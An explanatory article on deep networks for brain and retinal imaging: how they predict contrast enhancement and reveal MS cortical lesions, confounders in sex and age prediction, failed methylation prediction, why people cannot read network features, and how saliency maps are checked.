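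The radiologists may have scored lower because they lacked practice at this task. The network had trained on nearly 10,000 labelled examinations, whereas radiologists normally look at enhancement instead of predicting it. The radiologists also did not have the clinical history or earlier scans they would use at work, although the network had neither. Ruffle and colleagues say the score does not reflect the radiologists' ability in routine practice.

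The network could also have learned that examinations from certain collections usually show enhancement. The researchers considered testing this by leaving whole collections out of training, but decided against it because a network trained without, for example, African patients would probably work less well for them. The results therefore do not show how the network would perform at a new hospital. But balanced accuracy was still 79.0% on examinations from the researchers' own London hospital, where the network could not rely on differences between collections.

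The network also predicted where the enhancement would be. The Dice coefficient, the usual measure of overlap, is twice the volume that two outlines share divided by the sum of their volumes. Two outlines of 10 cm³ that share 7 cm³ therefore have a Dice coefficient of 0.7. The network reached at least 0.7 in half of the enhancing examinations. Some of this success may come from cues that radiologists know well. The network did best on meningiomas, tumours of the brain's lining that nearly always enhance. Of these, 93% reached a Dice coefficient of 0.3, compared with 76% of gliomas (tumours of the brain's supporting cells) before surgery.

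Results were weakest in children, who made up only 3% of the data. Balanced accuracy was 73.9%, with a confidence interval from 55.5% to 90.0%, the lower end of which is barely better than guessing. The network's segmentation reached a Dice coefficient of 0.3 for only 9 of the 20 enhancing tumours in children.

Whether the network is accurate enough to spare patients a contrast injection depends on how common enhancement is. Suppose 300 of 1,000 follow-up scans would enhance. At the measured rates, the network would correctly predict no enhancement for about 521 scans and wrongly predict it for about 26, so 95% of its "no enhancement" predictions would be right. In the test set, where 89% of examinations enhanced, only 51% of these predictions were right. Ruffle and colleagues suggest using the network to flag patients who should have a contrast scan, but do not consider it ready to replace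 such scans.

### Radiologists and the network together

The follow-up, *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues, 2025), tried two ways of combining radiologists and the network. In one, radiologists saw the network's prediction before answering. In the other, the radiologist's answer and confidence adjusted the network's output.

| Balanced accuracy | Alone | With the other's help |
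|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 69.8% | 74.3% |
| Network | 82.4% | 84.1% |

Eight of the eleven radiologists improved, one stayed the same and two got slightly worse. Their average time per case fell from 45.6 to 30.6 seconds. Yet a radiologist who always copied the network would have scored 82.4%, so the radiologists must have overruled it in many cases where it was right.

The network's gain from the radiologists' input is small compared with the uncertainty in its score, which has a confidence interval of 77.4% to 87.4% without that input. The pattern behind the gain is plausible, though. With the input, the network cleared 77.9% of non-enhancing cases, up from 72.7%, while the share of enhancing tumours it found fell by only one percentage point. The radiologists apparently noticed some of its false alarms, which suggests that they and the network did not rely on exactly the same features.

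### Lesions recovered by comparing images

In multiple sclerosis (MS), the immune system attacks myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres. Ordinary MRI shows the damage in white matter well but misses most lesions in the cortex, the brain's outer layer of grey matter, although they are closely linked to disability. *Multicenter Evaluation of AI-generated DIR and PSIR* attributes the missed lesions to their small size and low contrast.

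Contrast between lesions and normal cortex is low partly because myelin varies between the layers and areas of healthy cortex. *Quantitative Magnetic Resonance Imaging of Cortical Multiple Sclerosis Pathology* compared scans with post-mortem tissue and found that lesions had longer T1 and T2 times and a higher proton density than normal cortex. But the ranges of values overlapped, so no single brightness threshold could separate the two.

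Cortical lesions are easier to see on double inversion recovery (DIR) images, which suppress the signal from both fluid and white matter and so leave the lesions brighter than their surroundings. In *Superiority of 3D-DIR over 3D-FLAIR in the Detection of Cortical Lesions*, DIR images of 278 patients showed 435 cortical lesions, while FLAIR images of the same patients showed 144. But most hospitals do not take DIR images routinely.

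In July 2026, the University at Buffalo (2026) announced that a team led by Michael Dwyer had used AI to find cortical lesions in ordinary scans from ORATORIO, a completed trial of the MS drug ocrelizumab. The university reported more than 11,000 lesions in just over 700 patients, but epocrates' *AI finds hidden MS brain lesions on standard scans* (2026), a summary of the journal article for doctors, gives 10,366, or about 14 per patient.

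Zivadinov, Semy and colleagues (2026), in *Dura mater enhancement on 3T MRI is associated with cortical lesion burden*, describe how the same research group processes such scans:

1. Software aligns the images so that each voxel shows the same point in the brain on all of them.
2. It multiplies the FLAIR image by the T2-weighted one, voxel by voxel.
3. It divides the T1-weighted image by the T2-weighted one.
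4. A trained network generates an artificial DIR image from the ordinary images.
5. The software multiplies the artificial DIR image by the product from step 2. The group calls the result MMCLE, for multimodal cortical lesion enhancement.
6. A second network marks likely lesions, and an expert checks them against all the processed images.

Multiplying the images helps because a lesion affects several of them in the same place, while noise mostly does not. Suppose a lesion is 10% brighter than its surroundings on each of two images, and random noise changes each voxel by about 5%. In the product, the lesion is 21% brighter and the noise is about 7%. The lesion's contrast therefore rises from two to three times the noise, the same gain that comes from adding up weak cues.

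The network calculates the artificial DIR image from the ordinary scans, so the image cannot add any new measurement of the patient. The network can bring out a pattern that is spread over several scans, using what it has learned from other people's scans. It could also draw a lesion that the patient does not have, if its training data make one likely there.

The validation rested on expert opinion. According to Parsemus Foundation's *AI enhanced brain scans may improve research on multiple sclerosis* (2026), a panel examined all the image types together and agreed on which spots were lesions. Other reviewers then judged spots without knowing which type of image they were looking at. They recognised 86% of the panel's lesions on the combined image, compared with 38% and 15% on two conventional types. epocrates reports that they wrongly flagged 8.4%, and that an automatic detector caught 84.6%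 of the lesions using all the processed images and 68.9% using the best single one.

This comparison favours the combined image, because the panel could see that image when it drew up the list. If the panel listed a lesion based on that image alone, it would count as a success for the combined image and a miss for the conventional ones, even if the panel was mistaken. A real lesion that appeared on none of the images would not be counted. The 86% therefore measures agreement with the panel, and the share of real lesions that the method finds is unknown.

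Tissue samples or a far stronger 7-tesla scanner could provide an independent check. According to epocrates, neither was available, but Parsemus Foundation mentions a comparison with 7-tesla scans of a handful of patients. Even if that comparison took place, it included too few patients to establish the method's accuracy.

An earlier study, *Artificial double inversion recovery images can substitute conventionally acquired images*, tested artificial DIR images on scans of people who had died with MS, and identified 142 cortical lesions in 66 tissue samples. Of these, 76 were type III lesions, which start at the brain's outer surface, and only 6 were type I, which cross the border between cortex and white matter. In the ORATORIO scans, by contrast, 82% of the detected lesions lay at that border and 5.5% just beneath the surface. The patients and counting methods differed, but a gap this large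 suggests that the new method misses most surface lesions. According to Parsemus Foundation, tissue studies link surface lesions especially strongly to disability.

The response to treatment provides some indirect evidence that the detected spots are real lesions, since a drug should not affect noise. Medicom's conference report *Ocrelizumab significantly reduces new enlarging cortical lesions* describes how Dwyer and colleagues applied similar processing to the ORATORIO scans. However, ocrelizumab is known to reduce lesions in white matter, and many of the detected lesions lie right next to white matter, so the reduction may partly reflect the drug's effect there. Genentech, which makes the drug, paid for part of the imaging study.

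### Impossible to see or never learned

The MS study shows that lesions can be "invisible" because of the image rather than the limits of human eyesight. Reviewers recognised 15% or 38% of the lesions on conventional images, but 86% after a computer combined the images by multiplying millions of voxels, which people cannot do in their heads. The network helped to produce a picture that experts can read, so at least some of what it extracted was within human perception.

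Nobody has yet made such a picture for tumour enhancement. Ruffle and colleagues suggest that networks may use information in the scans "that human experts cannot perceive". Their experiment could not establish this, because the radiologists had never practised the task and got no feedback.

Two results fit the explanation that the readers lacked practice. First, their years of experience had no statistically significant relationship with their accuracy when they worked alone, as one would expect if everyday work does not teach this skill. With only eleven readers, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Second, the readers often disagreed with one another. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, which suggests they had no shared rule to apply.

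A training experiment could separate the two explanations. Radiologists would judge several hundred scans without contrast, see the contrast image after each answer, and then take a test on scans from new patients. If they performed nearly as well as the network, the features were visible all along and radiologists had not been taught to look for them. If they stopped improving far below the network's performance, the claim that people cannot perceive the features would be much stronger. Similar training has already helped people tell male retinas from female ones.

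### Sex and age from the brain

Peng and colleagues reported in 2021 that their network identified the sex of UK Biobank participants from brain MRI scans with 99.5% accuracy and estimated their age with an average error of 2.14 years. Radiologists have no reason to learn to tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, so the more interesting question is what the network uses to identify it.

The most obvious confounder is head size, since men's brains are larger on average. Suppose the difference is 1.4 standard deviations and brain size follows a bell curve in both sexes. Guessing "male" above the midpoint between the two averages and "female" below it would then be right 76% of the time from brain size alone.

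Stretching every scan to a standard size does not fully remove the effect of brain size on classifiers that predict sex. Large brains also have different proportions from small ones, such as relatively more white matter, and these differences remain after stretching. A stricter method is to compare men and women whose heads are equally large. Many earlier classifiers dropped to 70% accuracy or less when researchers controlled for size. But in 2023 Ebel and colleagues matched 1,166 people on the volume inside the skull and still reached more than 92% accuracy with logistic regression, a much simpler method than a deep network. The same model was 85% accurate on people from a different study. Size therefore explains part of these classifiers' accuracy, but apparently not all of it.

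Matching on size does not remove the effects of movement. Reuter and colleagues showed in 2015 that moving the head during a scan makes grey matter appear thinner and smaller than it is. The cortex does thin with age, but older people also tend to move more in the scanner. A network that predicts age can lower its loss by using both the anatomy and the blur from movement, and high accuracy alone does not show how much each contributes. The same applies to predicting sex if men and women in a collection differ in how much they move.

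A third concern is that networks can pick up traces of the scanner. In 2019 Glocker and colleagues took scans from two British studies, with participants matched on age and sex, and carefully processed them with standard methods. A classifier could still identify which study a scan came from with very high accuracy. If one study has more women or older participants than the other, a network can use these traces as a shortcut to predict sex or age. This is less of a concern within UK Biobank, which uses the same model of scanner at all its imaging centres.

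For age, researchers are often more interested in the network's errors than in its accuracy. They subtract a person's real age from the predicted one and interpret a positive difference, the "brain age gap", as a sign of poor brain health. The gap has a built-in bias, because a network that minimises squared error pulls uncertain predictions towards the average. Suppose the average age is 60 and the network typically predicts

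predicted age = 60 + 0.8 × (real age − 60)

A typical 80-year-old then gets a prediction of 76 and seems four years younger, while a typical 45-year-old gets 48 and seems three years older. Researchers have to correct for this before they compare groups of different ages. Movement during the scan can also mislead them. If a disease makes patients restless, their scans may look older even if their brains are no different from those of healthy people.

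### A marker that networks failed to find

Glioblastoma is an aggressive brain tumour that doctors treat with the drug temozolomide, which damages the tumour's DNA. The MGMT gene produces a protein that repairs this damage. In some tumours, chemical tags called methyl groups switch the gene off, and the drug then works better. Testing for this methylation requires a piece of the tumour, so it would be valuable to predict it from an MRI scan, which radiologists cannot do by eye.

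In an early study from 2017, Korfiatis and colleagues trained a network to classify single slices of a scan as methylated tumour, unmethylated tumour or no tumour, and reported an accuracy of 94.9%. A score of this kind can be high even if the network is poor at telling methylated from unmethylated tumours. If 80% of slices showed no tumour, for example, a network that recognised all of those and guessed the methylation status of the rest would be right 90% of the time.

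In 2021, the Radiological Society of North America and MICCAI, a society for medical image computing, ran a much larger test, a public competition to predict methylation from MRI. More than a thousand teams took part, and the winning entry had an AUC of only 0.62 on hidden cases. Kim and colleagues tested that entry on patients from a hospital in Seoul in 2022, and its AUC fell to 0.56. They also trained 420 models with different networks, image types and data. For about 80% of these models, accuracy on the test patients did not differ significantly from chance.

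Small test sets can make a field's early results look much better than this. Suppose a team tries 20 unrelated models, none of which predicts better than chance, and reports the best one. The table shows the AUC the team can expect to report.

| Test patients (half methylated) | Typical chance error in one AUC | Expected best AUC of 20 useless models |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| 200 | 0.04 | 0.58 |
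| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.53 |

With 50 patients, the best of the useless models would appear to beat the winner of the competition. The same selection happens across a field if teams do not publish disappointing results. Results can also be too high when slices from one patient are in both the training and the test data.

A confounder may explain other positive results. Gliomas with a mutation in the IDH gene usually also have a methylated MGMT gene. These tumours tend to occur in younger people and often look different on MRI. In a collection that mixes tumours with and without the mutation, a network can predict methylation from the type of tumour. The correlation is real, but it mostly disappears among glioblastomas without the mutation, the tumours for which doctors would most like a prediction.

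Despite these failures, MRI may contain a faint trace of methylation. An AUC of 0.56 or 0.62 is compatible with a weak dependence, and errors in the laboratory test that supplies the labels lower the score that any network can reach. Other image types might carry more information. Still, there was less physical reason to expect success with methylation than with enhancement. When the barrier between blood and brain breaks down, fluid can leak into the tissue and change its T1 and T2 even without a gadolinium injection, whereas methylation of a single gene need not change anything that an MRI scanner measures.

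## Why people cannot read the features

The radiologists who had trouble predicting tumour enhancement had never practised the task, but practice cannot make every feature readable. There are several other obstacles, and they call for different remedies. A pattern may be too faint for human vision, or it may not appear in any single picture on the screen. The evidence may be spread across so many voxels that nobody can point to it. A map of the network's weights may highlight places that have nothing to do with the disease. The network may also mix several features in one unit or use a feature that matches no human concept.

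### Faint patterns in noise

To find out how much people miss, vision scientists compare them with an ideal observer, a calculation that makes the best possible use of the information in an image. The calculation requires exact knowledge of the image's statistics, so researchers usually create the images themselves by adding a known pattern to random noise. For the most common kind of noise, the ideal observer forms a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights

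w = C⁻¹s

Here, s lists how much the pattern changes each pixel. C is the table of noise covariances (the average product of the noise in each pair of pixels), and C⁻¹ is its inverse. If the noise is independent and equally strong everywhere, the weights are proportional to the pattern, but if pixels share some of their noise, C⁻¹ adjusts the weights so that the shared part cancels.

A person's efficiency compares the contrast that the person and the ideal observer need for the same accuracy:

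efficiency = (contrast the ideal observer needs / contrast the person needs)²

At 25% efficiency, a person needs twice as much contrast as the ideal observer to perform equally well. If the ideal observer separates sick from healthy cases by two standard deviations (an AUC of 0.92), a person with 25% efficiency separates them by one (an AUC of 0.76).

*Discrimination tasks in simulated low-dose CT noise* (Abbey, Samuelson and colleagues, 2023) measured the efficiency of six people without medical training on simulated CT scans of the lung. Each trial showed two spots side by side, and the person had to pick the malignant-looking one, which was slightly larger, had a blurrier edge or had a darker centre. After practising, each person did 2,000 trials per condition. *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise* (Abbey and Eckstein, 2014) used a simpler target, a soft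 bright spot in several kinds of noise. The table gives the results of both studies.

| Task | Efficiency | Signal a person needs (ideal observer = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the larger spot | 25% | 2.0 |
| Pick the spot with the blurrier edge | 14% | 2.7 |
| Pick the spot with the darker centre | 30% | 1.8 |
| Decide whether a marked place contains a bright spot | 35–59% | 1.3–1.7 |
| Find a bright spot somewhere in the image | 63–82% | 1.1–1.3 |
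| Decide whether there is a bright spot, and find it | 78–92% | 1.0–1.1 |

People are close to ideal at finding a compact spot but much worse at judging small differences between spots they can see clearly. One likely reason is that noise in CT images is strongest in fine detail, whereas natural scenes vary most at coarse scales. For spot size and edge sharpness, the most reliable evidence was in differences at coarse scales, and people gave these too little weight.

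Processing the image can remove part of this obstacle. In the CT study, efficiency was on average 51% higher with the strongest smoothing than with none. Abbey and Eckstein took images with evenly distributed noise and filtered them so that the noise resembled that of natural scenes, and people did better. Such a filter adds no information about the target, so people improved because they could make better use of the information already in the image.

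People's low efficiency can explain why a network can detect a weaker signal than a person can, but a factor of two or three does not make a pattern invisible. Radiologists may also do better than the untrained people in these experiments.

### Textures that look like noise

Some patterns remain hard to see even at full strength. One example is a texture of dark (−1) and bright (+1) pixels in which the four pixels in every 2 × 2 block multiply to +1. Choosing the top row and left column at random and filling in the rest to fit produces this texture. As in random noise, each pixel is bright half the time, and any two pixels match half the time. Only the four-pixel product, which averages close to 0 in noise, distinguishes the two, much as only the product x₁x₂ revealed an edge in the two-pixel pictures.

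People can see this texture. But *Efficient processing of natural scenes in visual cortex* (Tesileanu, Piasini and Balasubramanian, 2022) reviews experiments in which other arrangements of four pixels produced textures that people could hardly distinguish from noise, even with the correlation at full strength. The arrangement makes no difference to a computer. A patch of 64 × 64 pixels contains nearly 4,000 groups of four, so the average product has a random error of about 0.016, and a computer could detect a correlation of 0.05, one twentieth of full strength.

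People are more sensitive to visual patterns that vary more in nature. In *Variance predicts salience in central sensory processing*, Hermundstad, Briguglio and colleagues (2014) showed four people textures for 120 milliseconds at a time and asked them to locate a strip that differed from its background. Each person made 47,520 judgements. They were most sensitive to correlations between pixels that share an edge, followed by diagonal pairs, groups of four and groups of three. These correlations follow the same order when ranked by how much they vary from place to place in natural photographs, and the relative sizes of sensitivity and variation matched almost perfectly. In *Efficient coding of natural scene statistics predicts discrimination thresholds for grayscale textures*, Tesileanu, Conte and colleagues (2020) found that the same rule predicts sensitivity to many greyscale textures.

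Human vision seems to concentrate on the statistics that are informative in natural scenes. Medical scans are not natural scenes, and a disease doesn't necessarily change the statistics that people see.

People may also overlook simple statistics. Katkov, Harris and Sagi (2015), in *Visual perception of order-disorder transition*, showed people four textures at a time, three of them random and one with some degree of order. An ideal observer, which was given the rule behind each texture, was nearly perfect at levels of order where people were still guessing. On most textures, people did worse than a calculation that only counted how often each of three brightness levels occurred. The participants were not told the rules, so the experiment is better evidence about untrained vision than about the limits of training.

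A computer can make such a texture visible by calculating the statistic for each small patch and displaying the result as brightness or colour. But someone has to know which statistic to calculate, and people cannot learn that from a network they cannot read.

### Relations that no single picture shows

A radiologist looks at an MRI scan one slice and one image type at a time. A network receives all the voxels together and can use relations between distant ones. Suppose a disease makes two voxels 40 slices apart either both brighter or both darker than their surroundings. Each voxel is bright in half of the people with the disease and half of those without it, so neither slice looks unusual on its own. A scan with 9.7 million voxels contains about 47 trillion pairs, too many for anyone to check by eye.

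The screen also shows fewer shades than the scan contains. Abbey and colleagues displayed their simulated CT images with a typical lung setting, which spreads a range of 1,500 units of density over 256 shades of grey. Each shade covers about six units, and everything outside the range appears black or white. A network that receives the original numbers loses none of this information.

Shrinking or blurring a picture also removes information. *Sensitivity to naturalistic texture relies primarily on high spatial frequencies*, a study that blurred and rescaled images, concludes that people recognise natural texture mainly from fine detail. A radiologist viewing a reduced scan may therefore miss a texture that would be visible at full size.

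The remedy is to calculate the relation and show it as a picture. In the multiple sclerosis study, multiplying several image types let reviewers recognise far more of the lesions. A combined image may help because it contains more information than any one of its sources or because it is easier to read, and a fair test has to distinguish these benefits. *The effect of multispectral image fusion enhancement on human efficiency* does this by comparing people with an ideal observer on images from single sensors, such as thermal cameras, and on images that combine two sensors. If people improve only as much as the ideal observer does, the combined image contains more information but is no easier to read.

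### Evidence without a location

Unlike a relation between two voxels, many predictions from brain scans have no single location, because each voxel is only weakly informative and a model has to combine many of them, as Mauri, Cerri and colleagues (2025) explain in *A lightweight generative model for interpretable subject-level prediction*.

The earlier calculation with 1,000 weak cues illustrates the difficulty. Suppose a disease makes 500 voxels brighter and 500 darker, each by a tenth of a standard deviation, and the voxels vary independently.

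| What the model uses | AUC |
|---|---|
| One voxel | 0.53 |
| The plain average of all 1,000 | 0.50 |
| All 1,000, each with the right sign | 0.99 |
| All but one, each with the right sign | 0.99 |
| Any 500, each with the right sign | 0.94 |

A common way to find out what a network uses is to cover part of the image and see whether the prediction gets worse. Here, covering one voxel changes almost nothing, and covering half the voxels still leaves a good prediction. Someone who tested small regions one at a time could wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

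Mauri and colleagues found similar redundancy in real scans. They trained one linear model to predict age using only a box around the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the middle of the brain, and another using only one hemisphere. Both models had an average error within 6% of that of a model that used the whole brain. So there is no single answer to where in the brain the evidence of age is.

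Comparing a plain average, like the one in the table, with a model that has a separate weight for each voxel can test whether information lies in the pattern across voxels. The average should predict as well as the model if all the voxels change in the same direction, but less well if the information lies in the pattern. *Neural representation of emotional valence in human amygdala and surrounding regions* applies this test to functional MRI recordings of brain activity to find out how the amygdala represents pleasant and unpleasant experiences.

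A researcher can make spread-out evidence readable by showing the effect of the whole pattern at once. Mauri and colleagues used their model to generate an average brain for each age, and to make a 47-year-old's scan look like an 80-year-old's. Thousands of small changes then appear as wider grooves and larger ventricles, which any radiologist would recognise. This works because age changes neighbouring voxels together. If the signs varied at random from voxel to voxel, the picture would look like noise, and people could read only the total score.

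### Weights that only cancel noise

Even when a model's weights are available, they can mislead people about which inputs are related to the label. A model can give a large weight to an unrelated input because that input cancels noise in another one. Such an input is called a suppressor variable. The standard example for brain scans comes from a 2014 paper by Haufe and colleagues.

Suppose a disease brightens voxel 1 but does not affect voxel 2. Both voxels also share the overall brightness of the scan, which varies from one examination to the next. If s is the disease signal and n is the shared brightness,

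x₁ = s + n
x₂ = n

The table shows four equally common cases.

| s (label) | n | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

Voxel 1's correlation with the label is 0.71, and voxel 2's is 0. The best predictor is x₁ − x₂, which equals the label exactly, so the weights are 1 and −1. A map that colours voxels by the size of their weights would mark both equally strongly, and a doctor might conclude that the disease affects voxel 2.

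The error can be much larger. If voxel 2 records the shared brightness at only a tenth of its strength, the best predictor becomes x₁ − 10x₂, which gives the useless voxel ten times the weight of the useful one. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) reports a proof by Wilming and colleagues that many popular explanation methods can give suppressor variables arbitrarily high importance, even in a linear example with two inputs. In photographs, a suppressor could be a piece of background that shows how bright the lighting was.

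Mauri and colleagues' model shows the same effect in real brain scans. It describes a scan t as

t = m + x w_G + η

where m is the average scan, x is the person's age relative to the average, w_G is a map of how each voxel changes with age, and η is noise. To predict age from a scan, the model uses a different map, w_D = C⁻¹w_G, which has the same form as the ideal observer's weights.

The effect map w_G showed a thinner cortex and larger ventricles, as expected with age, and hardly changed with the number of training scans. The prediction map w_D changed considerably with the number of scans and did not resemble the known effects of ageing. The strongest noise patterns the model had learned included the overall brightness of the scan and gradual changes in brightness across the image, which come from the scanner. Because of C⁻¹, the model's weights served partly to cancel these patterns.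 Maps from a deep network and from another linear method were just as hard to match to the biology of ageing.

*Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding* (Kia, Vega Pons and colleagues, 2017) gives three general reasons why these maps are hard to interpret: the inputs correlate strongly with one another, the signal is weak compared with the noise, and there are very many inputs.

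People can also make the opposite error of dismissing an informative input, because a model may give it little weight when another input already supplies the same information. In *Multivariate age-related variations in quantitative MRI maps*, two of the four types of map got small weights in a combined analysis, although both were significantly related to age when the researchers tested them separately.

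Such errors matter when people use explanations to look for shortcuts. If a map highlights the scanner's brightness, a reader may suspect that the network uses it to guess the diagnosis, when the network is correcting for it. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) argues that a method cannot answer questions about confounders if it cannot distinguish suppressor variables from inputs that are statistically related to the label.

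### A correction and its limits

For linear models, Haufe and colleagues proposed a correction that replaces each weight with a measure of how strongly the input varies together with the model's output. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings*, which used the correction to find out which brain areas contributed to a speech decoder, gives the formula. For a model with one output, it is

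a = Σ_x w / (variance of the output)

Here Σ_x is the table of covariances between the inputs. In the example with two voxels, voxel 1 has a variance of 2, voxel 2 has a variance of 1, their covariance is 1, and the output has a variance of 1. The corrected values are therefore

a₁ = 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1
a₂ = 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0

The correction removes voxel 2 from the map, but the new map no longer shows what the model uses. Mauri and colleagues applied the correction to their two restricted age models, one limited to the area around the ventricles and the other to a single hemisphere. The corrected maps looked almost the same, and each marked areas that its model did not use. This happened because the correction depends on the weights only through the model's predictions, and the two models made similar predictions. A corrected map can show only where the scan varies with the prediction,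 while the original weights show only how the model calculates it.

The map w_G shows the effect of a disease only if the disease changes the scan, rather than the other way round, and if the model accounts for every confounder. Mauri and colleagues demonstrated why confounders matter with 100 Alzheimer's patients, aged 77 on average, and 336 healthy people, aged 44 on average. When they left age out of the model, its accuracy fell only from 88.1% to 87.4%, but the map of the "disease effect" now largely showed normal ageing.

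The formula can fail completely for nonlinear networks. In the two-pixel edge detector, neither pixel alone correlates with the output, so the correction would give both a value of 0, even though together they determine the output. A deep network also has no single list of weights from input to output. Its ReLU units switch on and off, so its sensitivity to each voxel changes from one image to the next.

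Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, try to avoid this problem by approximating the network near one image with a linear model and correcting that model's weights. Their method marked fewer irrelevant areas than other methods on the XAI-TRIS images. Those images contain simple shapes in known places, so the result does not establish that the method works on brain scans, where nobody knows the right answer.

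### Units with several meanings

Units inside the network are also hard to read because a single unit often responds to unrelated things. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues described a unit in an image network that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such units polysemantic.

One explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units. Suppose a layer has six units and must represent fifteen features that rarely occur together. It can represent each feature with a different pair of units, since six units form fifteen pairs. Each unit then responds to five different features, so someone who studies one unit at a time will find no consistent meaning, even though every pair has one. If they look only at the few images that activate a unit most, and these all show cats, they may call it a cat detector and miss the other four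 features.

The remedy is to look for combinations of units instead of single units, which sparse autoencoders are designed to do. If the method works, each combination it finds should respond to only one kind of thing.

### Features without a name

A network may cleanly represent a feature that people have no word for. Researchers have compared human and network categories using an odd-one-out task, in which people see three objects and choose the one that fits least. A statistical model then uses many of these choices to score every object on a few dozen dimensions, such as how much it has to do with food. For a network, researchers check which two of the three images have the most similar representations and count the third as its choice.

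In 2025, Mahner and colleagues used this method to compare people with an image classifier. The human dimensions were mostly about meaning, such as whether something is an animal. The network's dimensions were more about visual properties such as colour, shape and texture. Some of the network's dimensions seemed easy to name, but comparing them directly with the human dimensions revealed substantial differences. A name that fits a feature's highest-scoring images may therefore misdescribe the feature.

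The mismatch depends on how the network was trained. Du and colleagues, also in 2025, gave the task to language models, including one that accepts images, and found dimensions that people could interpret and that resembled the human ones. These models learn from human descriptions, which favors categories that people have words for in a way that training on scans and diagnoses does not. Both studies used everyday objects, which people have plenty of words for, so the mismatch could be larger for medical scans.

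People can learn some of the missing concepts. For example, they have learned to tell male from female retinas and have learned new concepts from a self-taught chess program. To learn a concept, they need examples in which the feature is clearly present or absent, and a test on new cases.

### Ordinary features in disguise

A sceptic could argue that most "unreadable" features are ordinary ones displayed badly, and that the rest are artefacts. Several results support this. The cortical lesions became visible in a better picture. Familiar signs explained most of the variation in the knee pain network's scores. Image settings accounted for part of the ability to recognise race in X-rays.

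The comparison of age models supports the same conclusion. Mauri and colleagues' linear model has an effect map that is easy to read, and it generally predicted age better than a deep network with up to 2,600 training scans. The deep network did better only with more scans. It may then have used a pattern that the linear model could not express, but this could still be a familiar change that does not progress linearly with age. Researchers had also aligned all the scans beforehand, which made the task easier for a simple model.

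Even adversarial changes may be less strange than they look. Springer and colleagues linked many non-robust features to parts of familiar patterns. They also found that attacks designed on robust networks, whose features are easier for people to interpret, were better at fooling other networks than attacks designed on ordinary ones. This suggests that the two types of network rely on related features.

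But the texture experiments show that the objection does not hold in every case. People can barely see some four-pixel correlations even at full strength and high contrast, although these correlations are precisely defined and are not artefacts. Networks trained on photographs may have little use for them because they carry little information in natural scenes. Researchers do not yet know whether diseases produce similar patterns in scans.

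When a particular feature resists reading, the following signs can help to identify the obstacle. More than one may apply.

| Obstacle | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | People fail even when the isolated pattern is in front of them | Filter the image, or calculate the statistic and show it as brightness |
| Display | People succeed once a computer combines slices or image types | Show the combination as a picture |
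| Spread | Covering any small region barely changes the prediction | Show the effect of the whole pattern at once |
| Misleading weights | The map marks an input that is unrelated to the label | For linear models, map how inputs vary with the output; for deep networks, only partial remedies exist |
| Mixed encoding | One unit responds to unrelated things | Look for combinations of units with a single meaning |
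| No matching concept | The feature responds consistently, but nobody can name it | Teach it with clear examples and test people on new cases |

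## Methods for reading the features, and how well they work

Several methods turn part of a network's calculation into something people can inspect. They need different inputs, and researchers have to check the results in different ways.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | A trained network and one image | The image with the most influential areas marked | Change the weights and see whether the map changes |
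| Before-and-after images | A trained network and one image | Altered versions that raise or lower the output | Measure the same difference in real images |
| Small-patch network | Labelled images | A prediction, and a score for every patch | Compare its accuracy with that of an unrestricted network |
| Sparse autoencoder | The representations of many inputs | A list of features, few of them active at a time | Test whether a description of a feature predicts when it is active |
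| Teaching | Examples with and without a feature | People who may have learned it | Test them on new examples |

### How a saliency map is made

The simplest saliency map shows how much the output would change if each pixel alone became slightly brighter. It uses slopes, as training does, but keeps the weights fixed. In the two-pixel edge detector, the slopes are 1 and −1 when the left pixel is brighter, so a map of their sizes marks both pixels equally.

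Grad-CAM, a popular method, starts from the last convolutional layer instead. Each feature in that layer is a coarse grid with one value for each region of the image. The map takes four steps:

1. Run the image through the network and choose an output, such as "male".
2. For each feature k, average the slope of that output over the whole grid. The result is the feature's weight, α_k.
3. In each grid cell, multiply the value of every feature by its weight and add up the products.
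4. Replace negative sums with zero and enlarge the grid to the size of the image.

Suppose two features have weights of 0.5 and −0.2. A cell where their values are 4 and 1 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 and appears bright on the map. A cell where their values are 0 and 5 gets −1, which the method replaces with 0.

In their study of retinal photographs, Delavari and colleagues sharpened this coarse map by multiplying it by a finer one from guided backpropagation, which passes slopes back through the network to the pixels and discards negative slopes at every ReLU. The combined maps highlighted the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye), the blood vessels and, to some extent, the fovea (the point of sharpest vision).

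The review *AI-driven multimodal retinal imaging for early detection and risk stratification* recommends using saliency maps to confirm that a model uses plausible structures, such as vessels, and not artefacts. But a saliency map can only confirm this if the map depends on what the network has learned.

### Maps that survive random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues proposed testing this by replacing the network's weights with random numbers. For a linear model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the map consists of the slopes w₁ and w₂, so new weights produce a new map. In deep networks, they randomised the layers one after another from the output back until all were random, or randomised a single layer and left the rest intact, and compared the maps before and after. A second test compared maps from a normally trained network with maps from one trained on shuffled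 labels.

Rank correlation is one way to compare two maps. It is 1 if they put the pixels in the same order of importance and around 0 if they are unrelated. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM depended on neither the weights nor the training data. Nie and colleagues proposed in 2018 that this happens because guided backpropagation discards negative slopes, which makes it partly reconstruct the image whatever the network has learned.

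Delavari and colleagues used that combination on retinal photographs. The optic disc and the vessels have the sharpest edges in such a photograph, and a simple edge-detecting filter would outline them too, so the maps alone are weak evidence that the network used these structures. They had also trained a network on shuffled labels, as the second test requires, but their article compares only the accuracy of the two networks.

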